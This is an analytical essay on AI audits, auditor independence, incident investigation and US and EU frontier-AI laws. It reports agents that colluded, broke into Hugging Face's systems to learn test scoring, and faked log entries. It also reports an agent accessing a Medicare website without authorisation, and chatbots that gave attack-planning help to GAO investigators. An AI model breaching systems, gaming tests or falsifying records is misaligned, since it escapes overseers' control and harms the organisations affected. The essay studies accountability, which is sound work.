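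For each of the 179, they looked for a specific, proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on who could use it. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154, or 86%.

They also checked whether governments had used the findings. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some uptake in policy, but only one case involved binding action. The audits have therefore led to little binding law so far, despite hopes that they would teach legislators what to require. However, laws take years to pass, and many of the findings are recent.

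The 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the dangers that outsiders reported. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps because the announcement would help attackers or embarrass the company. It may also announce a fix without saying who found the fault, or replace the model before anybody asks. Developers may have dealt with other problems in confidential tests before release, and a search of published reports would miss any that were never published.

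If companies documented every response, the 25 on record mean they responded to 14% of the significant findings. If they documented half, the true figure is 28%, and if they documented only one in seven, they responded to nearly all of the findings. The study doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth, because nobody outside the companies knows how often they respond without documenting it.

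In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises from 2023, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may keep its promises without publishing any evidence.

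Even a public improvement after an audit may have a cause other than the audit. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, posed as people planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got usable information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in each case within 12 hours of testing.

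The developers said they had since strengthened their safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and said the new model generally refused more of them. The GAO didn't verify this independently. Even if it is true, OpenAI might have made the new model more cautious anyway. This is presumably why Casper and his co-authors counted a company's response only if the company itself connected it with the finding.

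How much the 86% figure matters depends partly on why someone wants audits. If audits are valuable only because they prevent harm, a silent fix is as good as a public one, and the figure is a poor proxy for what matters. On the procedural view, fixing a dangerous fault without telling anyone is a failure in itself, because the company has made people safer without being accountable to them. The Belfer Center study therefore comes much closer to measuring accountability than safety, and its result on accountability is fairly damning.

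### Who tests the models, and who pays

The Indian auditors misreported because the plants they judged were also their customers. AI developers have even more control over most of the tests they publish, because they run those tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

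An outside tester can also be independent at one stage and not at another. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time and let them choose their own methods. The evaluators then gave their analyses and raw data to DeepMind, whose own experts rated how serious the harms were and wrote the reports. Evaluators in that position don't need to soften their findings to please the client, because the client decides how serious the findings are.

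This evidence doesn't show that AI evaluators are dishonest. The Gujarat audits were routine work done at cut prices, and the regulator barely read the reports. Many AI evaluators care about the dangers they study and have reputations to protect, and outsiders can repeat some of their tests. But the Gujarat auditors didn't need to be unusually dishonest for the system to fail, since the same firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI evaluators also face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

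Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's experience suggests that payment is the most urgent of these issues, because auditors there still invented readings even though the state certified them, rotated them and could strike them off.

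The Gujarat remedy would need adapting. A central fund could pay AI auditors and a regulator could assign them, as long as there were enough competent auditors to choose from. Repeating a fifth of the tests would be harder, because two competent red teams may find quite different flaws in the same model, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. A large gap between chimney readings is therefore suspicious, but a regulator that cut an AI auditor's pay for every disagreement would teach auditors to copy one another.

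An independent auditor also achieves little without seeing what matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals little about the risks inside the company. It recommends giving them much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees have. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. Nobody has yet shown that developers act on the results more often than on those of ordinary tests, though an assessor working inside the company should find it easier to check whether they have acted.

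### Where audits seem to have worked

Audits and inspections seem to have changed behaviour where companies expected the findings to harm them. In Gujarat, the plants with the most to fear from the regulator cleaned up most. In California, the inspectors could impose penalties themselves. The companies in *Actionable Auditing* faced no legal penalty but did face bad publicity about a fault their customers could understand. By contrast, New York's law attaches no consequence to a biased result, and hardly any findings in the Belfer Center study led to binding action.

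In the two cases with the clearest evidence about auditors, someone could also check the results. Engineers could sample the same chimney again, and Raji and Buolamwini could run the same test on the new software. For most of the findings in the Belfer Center study, outsiders can't tell whether the company responded. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the tests behind them are rigorous and feed into decisions. The old audits in Gujarat failed on both counts, since the auditors didn't measure properly and the regulator didn't read their reports.

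The number of inspections seems to matter less than who carries them out, which sites they visit and what happens afterwards. Doubling inspections in Gujarat achieved little, but changing how auditors were assigned and paid achieved a good deal without more audits. A government that wanted to improve AI audits could similarly spend any extra money on checking a few auditors' work instead of ordering more reports.

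This comparison is less controlled than any of the experiments it draws on. The cases differ in industry, country and decade as well as in payment and penalties, and only the Gujarat studies varied any of these conditions at random. AI audits could well fail even with independent auditors and severe penalties, for example because nobody yet knows how to test for the most serious dangers.

The companies' safety policies don't yet meet these conditions consistently. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the leading developers have published fuller policies than before, but these sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

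### From frequent harms to rare ones

None of these studies measured effects on catastrophes, and none could have, because catastrophes are too rare. Suppose 1% of firms had a disaster each year and inspections reduced disasters by 9.4%, the same as for injuries. To detect that effect reliably, a study would need about 167,000 firm-years in each group, which would take more than 33,000 years with five firms per group.

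The percentage may not apply to disasters, because injuries and disasters can have different causes, as they did at Texas City. The effect is more likely to extend to disasters when the common failure and the rare one have the same cause. For example, an audit that makes managers stop dismissing their testers' warnings could prevent both the deletion of some hospital bookings and a much worse failure.

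The evidence about auditors' honesty applies better to AI, because the temptation to please a client doesn't depend on how often disasters happen, and may even be stronger when they are rare. In Gujarat, engineers could expose an invented reading within weeks, but an AI auditor who clears a dangerous model to keep a client may not be caught for years. A regulator could test the auditor with planted flaws, but she could do well on those and still give in to pressure from a real client.

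The worst polluters in Gujarat improved most, which is encouraging because a regulator of AI also cares most about the worst cases. But those polluters were easy to identify once someone took an honest sample, and the regulator could punish them for what they were already emitting. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe by taking a sample. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings where the tests took place. Paying auditors properly would give them a reason to report what they find, but they would still need a way to detect dangerous models.

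## Incident reviews as learning and as an account to those harmed

After a fault has hurt someone, a developer can prevent a repeat or answer to the victims without doing both. In the hospital case, it could quietly remove the agent's permission to delete records. It could instead tell the patients exactly what happened and apologise but leave the permission in place, and another hospital might lose its bookings next month.

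Before a release, the aims of protecting people and giving them an explanation are harder to tell apart, because the people who want an explanation are also the people an audit might protect. If a developer owes a review to people it has already harmed, the reason can't be that the review will prevent their injury. The reason could still be instrumental, since a public inquiry may deter other developers, restore trust or help victims win compensation. Reviews therefore narrow the dispute between the instrumental and procedural views but don't settle it.

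### Learning from air crashes

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the only objective of an accident investigation is prevention, not blame or liability. In the United States, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) study the wreckage and flight recorders, interview witnesses and determine a probable cause. The airline and the manufacturer send experts to help, but the board runs the investigation and can compel evidence. It can only make recommendations and can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

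Investigators avoid blame partly so that people will talk to them. A mechanic who expects to lose his licence for admitting a mistake probably won't admit it. Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. Investigators who stop at "pilot error" may never ask why the instructions were so easy to misread.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report such near misses. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it promptly can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

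Flying has become much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death had fallen from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training surely account for much of that, although some of those improvements resulted from investigations. Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley came closer to isolating the effect of learning in a 2016 study of US airlines between 1990 and 2007. They found that airlines' safety improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses whose danger was obvious, but not after near misses that looked less alarming.

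That is fairly good evidence that airlines learn from failures, but it can't show how much of the learning comes from blame-free investigation, because the study included no airlines without it. Learning can also come too late. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators published a preliminary report within about a month, and the American regulator told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault, but other 737 MAXs kept flying. The following March, the same flight-control software contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed another 157 people.

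### The duty to investigate a death

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), which concerned three IRA members whom British soldiers had shot dead in Gibraltar, the European Court of Human Rights held that the article also requires an effective official investigation when the state's agents kill someone. The court set out what this involves in *Jordan v United Kingdom* (2001), after a police officer shot an unarmed man in Belfast:

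- The state must start the investigation itself, without waiting for the family to complain.
- The investigators must be independent of the people involved in the death.
- They must act promptly, and their inquiry must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified and of leading to the punishment of those responsible.
- The public must be able to scrutinise the investigation or its results sufficiently to secure accountability in practice.
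- The family must be able to take part as far as it needs to in order to protect its legitimate interests.

The court calls this an obligation of means, not of result. The authorities must take reasonable steps to secure the evidence, but they don't breach the duty just because they fail to establish the truth or convict anyone. In 2005, London police shot and killed Jean Charles de Menezes after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2016 the court found that the United Kingdom had investigated his death adequately.

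A state can also breach the duty when it is not responsible for the death. In *Šilih v Slovenia* (2009), a young man died after hospital treatment in 1993, before Slovenia joined the Convention. The court could not rule on whether Slovenia had violated his right to life, but it found a violation because the Slovenian courts had dealt with his parents' case too slowly.

### Whether the duty shows intrinsic value

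A law can't sensibly require what nobody can guarantee, so the phrase "means, not result" doesn't prove that the court values investigation for its own sake. Doctors also have a duty to take care rather than to cure, and we value their care mainly because it makes a cure more likely.

The court's own reasons are largely instrumental. In *Jordan*, it said that the essential purpose of an investigation was to make the laws that protect life effective and, where state agents are involved, to hold them to account for deaths under their responsibility. It wanted investigators to act promptly to maintain public confidence in the rule of law. Someone who holds the instrumental view could explain the whole duty to investigate by its effects. Police officers who know that an investigation will follow every shooting have a reason to shoot less readily, and families who trust the investigators are more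 likely to come forward with evidence.

A British case is harder to explain that way. In 2000, a racist cellmate murdered Zahid Mubarek, a 19-year-old prisoner at Feltham in west London. A court convicted the killer, the Prison Service investigated its own failings and recommended changes, and its head admitted to the family that it had failed their son. These steps had already achieved much of what an inquiry might, but the House of Lords ruled in 2003 that Article 2 required an independent public investigation in which the family could take part.

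Lord Bingham listed the purposes of such an investigation. It should bring the full facts to light, expose culpable conduct, allay unjustified suspicion and correct dangerous practices. It should also give relatives the satisfaction of knowing that lessons from the death may save other lives. That satisfaction would be misplaced if nobody had learned anything, so even the benefit to the family isn't wholly separate from prevention.

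But even if the prison had become perfectly safe before the inquiry began, it would seem wrong to tell Mubarek's parents that nobody needed to explain why he had been sharing a cell with that man. The state had locked him up and owed them an answer. If so, the inquiry has constitutive value as part of how the state answers to them, in addition to the value of any harm it prevents. The ruling is consistent with this moral judgement but doesn't prove it, because judges can impose a duty for purely practical reasons.

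Article 2 binds states, and the AI breaches of 2026 discussed below killed nobody, so the duty doesn't apply to them directly. It is still a demanding model of what answering for an incident involves.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

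They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they had to ask OpenAI for anything else they needed.

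They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at finding out how the test would be scored than at stealing the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat. Accident investigators hope for this kind of finding because it points to something a developer can change.

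To check whether their data was complete, the researchers traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Reading the data was a bigger problem because many of the records ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). The researchers delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the records also contained entries that the original agents had faked, although the fakes the researchers found were small and obvious tests.

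The review was valuable for learning, but narrow. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. The questions excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR wants later investigations to cover both. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Major air crash investigations often take a year or more.

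The report fell further short as an account to those harmed. The agreed questions didn't cover how far the intrusion had gone, which Hugging Face and its customers presumably wanted to know. They also didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, so the report doesn't identify who at OpenAI made which decisions. A family in a case like Mubarek's would find that omission hard to accept.

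OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the access the NTSB gets, and suggested compelling companies by law if they refused.

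OpenAI later announced assessments by four outside organisations, including METR. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, complained that OpenAI still had too much control. It could, for example, withhold information to protect its intellectual property and choose which employees Apollo Research spoke to.

### The Medicare breach and the parliamentary hearing

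After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched for similar incidents and found another. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent reached some non-public data, including aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed any patient's records.

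Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament in November:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
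| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the website offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days after recording the incident before it told anyone in the Australian government. The weakness in the website remained unfixed during that time, so OpenAI failed to help prevent harm as well as to account promptly for the incident.

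On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) reports that he also said the email went to an obscure address because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

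The hearing came closer than the Hugging Face review to what Article 2 would require. Representatives of the public whose website OpenAI's agent had entered publicly questioned a senior executive, who had to give reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes. But a committee can't tell from a hearing alone whether an explanation is true. An investigator with access to OpenAI's emails could have checked who knew about the breach in August and what they said about telling Australia.

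Kwon's answers were also useful for learning. If staff treated the breach as a technical matter, OpenAI can correct that by making someone responsible for telling governments. Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Demanding answers can therefore uncover a cause that studying the agents' behaviour would miss.

The documents show that the government was slow to tell the public too. Its health agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister revealed the breach about two weeks after OpenAI's email. The government may have had good reasons, such as fixing the weakness before hackers heard about it. But the public still depends on a government to pass on any account it receives on their behalf.

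### When learning and accountability conflict

Annex 13 keeps blame out of an investigation, while *Jordan* requires an inquiry that can lead to punishment. One inquiry can't easily do both. A witness who knows investigators will pass her statement to a prosecutor has reason to say as little as possible. A family told only that "a communication failure occurred" may reasonably ask whose failure it was.

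English judges had to choose between these aims after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in 2015, killing 11 people. The pilot survived and talked to accident investigators. The police, who were considering a prosecution, asked the High Court for the investigators' material. In 2016, the court let them have cockpit footage but not the pilot's statements, because releasing those would discourage people from speaking frankly after future accidents.

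The same division could work for AI. An agent's logs resemble the cockpit film because they record what it did whether or not anyone later fears prosecution. A company could give the full logs to investigators and a version without secrets or attack methods to the people it harmed. Employees' statements resemble the pilot's interviews. The law could keep them confidential within a technical review, while a separate body establishes who was responsible using evidence it gathers itself. Two inquiries would cost more than one, and the separate body might never learn what employees had told the technical reviewers.

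Companies may ask for similar protection for themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, suggests that Europe could create an aviation-style "safe harbor" that shields developers from sanctions for incidents they report. Australia's experience gives the idea some support, because it might lead another company to conclude that keeping quiet is safer. Kwon agreed that the Australian government might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. After receiving it, the government set up a task force to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken the law.

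This also matters to people who care most about answerability. In an invented example, AI agents harm 100 organisations in a year. If the law protects developers that come forward, they tell 80 of the victims what happened, but nobody is punished. Without that protection, they tell only 50. Those 50 may also learn who was responsible and see them penalised, but 30 victims who would have been told under the protective law won't know that an agent harmed them, so they can't demand an account from anyone.

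The argument for leniency is weaker if investigators don't need the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues had to worry about discouraging future invitations because OpenAI could have refused to let them in. NTSB investigators don't need an airline's invitation. LawAI recommends that California give its emergency services agency the power to compel records and testimony after an AI incident, bring in outside experts and publish its findings. It also wants developers to preserve the evidence for five years. With those powers, the state would have less need to offer the company confidentiality and could reserve it for frightened employees. But the state can investigate only incidents it knows about, and in both of these cases much of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers.

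## What each view asks of an audit law

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires the developer of an advanced AI model to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require this, in 2028. Other laws require safety plans, tests or incident reports, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationally but might override state laws. People who support an audit law can want quite different ones, depending on why they value audits.

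### The duties now in law

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027, but its most burdensome duties start a year later. Those duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

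The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate sent to the House, requires an auditor to check once a year whether the company has complied. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials she reasonably needs, though the company can make her read them on its premises and restrict her note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

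Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so it might not have qualified unless officials decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law does not require anyone to investigate a reported incident.

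California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but it doesn't require audits. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, described in another briefing on Mondaq (2026), which regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law will have to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matters at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary licence for "independent verification organisations". If someone harmed by an AI model sues, the company's audit under that law will be relevant to the case but won't settle it.

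Days later, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws. He also asked for recommendations by mid-November on placing verifiers inside AI companies and on requiring reports whenever a developer loses control of a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like the California law, it requires frameworks and incident reports, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws follow the same core template, and Illinois's most notable addition is the compulsory audit.

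The European Union's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, the providers of such models have had to test them adversarially, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Act doesn't require an outside audit, but companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, a rule that would probably cover a case like Hugging Face.

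| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required | Within 15 days |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register from 2029 | Regulated but not required | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Not required | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Within 72 hours |
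| EU AI Act | Duties on these models in force | Only under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | Without undue delay |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Yearly, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers | Within 72 hours |

### The federal bill and the state laws

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had more than $50 million in revenue, to undergo a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. A developer that had spent $10 billion and had more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

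The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. The department could also order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, which is the closest any of these American laws or bills comes to a compulsory incident review by outsiders. The bill counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

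The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targeted. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the bill, which would now let state laws survive if they protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text still hadn't appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers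 of that Congress, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The administration has tried to weaken state laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal rules override state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Neither measure is a statute, and the three state laws still stand.

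The argument for overriding state laws is mainly about consistency. In a 1 December debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said that differing state rules could push some services out of states where compliance is too hard. Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. On audits, Schruers's worry has some merit, since a developer gains little from commissioning three reports on the same framework. But Illinois already lets developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, if one exists and includes an independent audit, so Congress could avoid the duplication without overriding the state.

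The July bill only loosely fits the charge, which a sceptic might make, that audits shield the powerful. It would have overridden state laws that are themselves about disclosure and audits, and it kept laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI and protections for minors. The part on emergency orders is more troubling for a sceptic. Trahan's summary calls these orders the exclusive means for any federal actor to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

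Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a draft federal bill Anthropic circulated privately would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. The draft also listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, although a drafting error seems to have left that clause without effect. Wiblin is campaigning for more pressure on AI companies. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state laws. If Wiblin's account is right, the draft is better evidence for the sceptic than the FRONTIER Act, because a power to halt a model is a stronger rule than an audit.

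### Five choices in an audit law

An audit law has to settle who sees the results, what the company must do about them, what role the people at risk have, who chooses and pays the auditor, and when legislators will review the law. If the law leaves one of these open, the company usually decides it.

Someone who holds the instrumental view would judge each clause by how much harm it is likely to prevent for its cost. On the procedural view, the test is whether the clause makes the company answer to those it puts at risk. A sceptic would ask how a company could satisfy the clause without becoming any safer, and whether anyone would find out. They would probably want something like this:

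| | Instrumental view | Procedural view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Publication** | Publish what helps others reduce the risk; show the regulator everything | Publish the conclusions and the reasons, except details that would help an attacker | Publish what the auditor could not see or test; forbid companies to present a pass as proof of safety |
| **Duty to fix** | Fix a fault if the repair is worth its cost, and have the auditor check it | Fix it or publicly justify leaving it; a bad finding must be able to stop a release | Fix it, and have someone else retest a sample of the repairs |
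| **Affected people** | Let them report faults and incidents | Let them question the company before release, and tell them what happened after an incident | Let staff and users reach the auditor directly; drop consultations that can't change anything |
| **Choosing and paying the auditor** | A regulator chooses and a central fund pays | Someone answerable to the public chooses | Anyone but the developer chooses, and the regulator tests the auditor with planted flaws |
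| **Review or repeal** | Review regularly; repeal if the expected benefit falls below the cost | Review regularly; repeal only if something else makes the company answer | Let the law expire unless the audits have been finding faults and getting them fixed |

### Where the views agree

All three views imply that the developer shouldn't choose and pay its own auditor. On the instrumental and sceptical views, the reason is that auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported far more honestly once the plants stopped choosing them. On the procedural view, letting the developer do so would be wrong even if every auditor were honest, because an auditor the company can replace doesn't act for the public.

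Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act follows this advice. Both ban financial ties and fees that depend on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year. The federal bill would at least require the largest developers to choose from a list of licensed verifiers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, because a single claim could bankrupt an audit firm, but it would also leave victims with little legal recourse against a careless verifier.

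There may also be too few auditors to assign. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski point out that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for the auditors it requires. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a standard but would have to acquire expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI laboratories have that expertise, but many have research ties with the developers that the Malackowskis think the law forbids. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would profit from a bigger profession, but the shortage they describe is plausible. A regulator could start by assigning auditors from a short list and rotating them.

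Each view also requires the company to respond to what the auditor finds. In Illinois, the auditor recommends improvements to how the company ensures compliance, but the law doesn't require the company to adopt them. The company can be fined for breaking its framework, so a finding that it did may have consequences if the attorney general sues.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger, because it would require a prompt reply to the verifier and let the Commerce Department write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. But the bill would make the company publish the verifier's report, with redactions, and not its own reply. The public could read that a safeguard was inadequate without learning what the company proposed to do about it. Someone who wants audits only for safety might not mind, as long as the department read the reply. On the procedural view, the reply is what people are owed, and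 requiring the company to publish it too would take almost no extra work.

### Where they conflict

Illinois lets the company redact the audit report if it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it safely can. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy. People who hold any of the three views should be unhappy with that, since a regulator can't act on a danger that the company has blacked out. The FRONTIER Act would give officials the verifier's full report on request and let them challenge a redaction as too broad. That would satisfy most people who hold the instrumental view. Defenders of the procedural view would still want to know who represents the public when the company and the department agree to keep something secret.

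The two views disagree most sharply about the people at risk. Under Illinois's SB 315, anyone can report a critical safety incident, but the state has to review only the reports that developers send. Nobody harmed by a violation can sue under the act. Incident reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2029. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's records and the developer reports it to the state within 72 hours. SB 315 gives the hospital no right to be told, although other laws might. On the instrumental view, this is a flaw only because the hospital may be unable to protect itself, and a quick warning from the state would fix it. On the procedural view, the developer also owes the hospital an explanation, which SB 315 requires it to give to the state instead.

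The FRONTIER Act would give the public a say earlier, because the department would have to invite comments before adopting minimum requirements for safety frameworks. People could influence the standard but not the judgement that a particular model meets it. Solum's distinction between making a rule and applying it suggests that a defender of participation wants the public to have a say in both.

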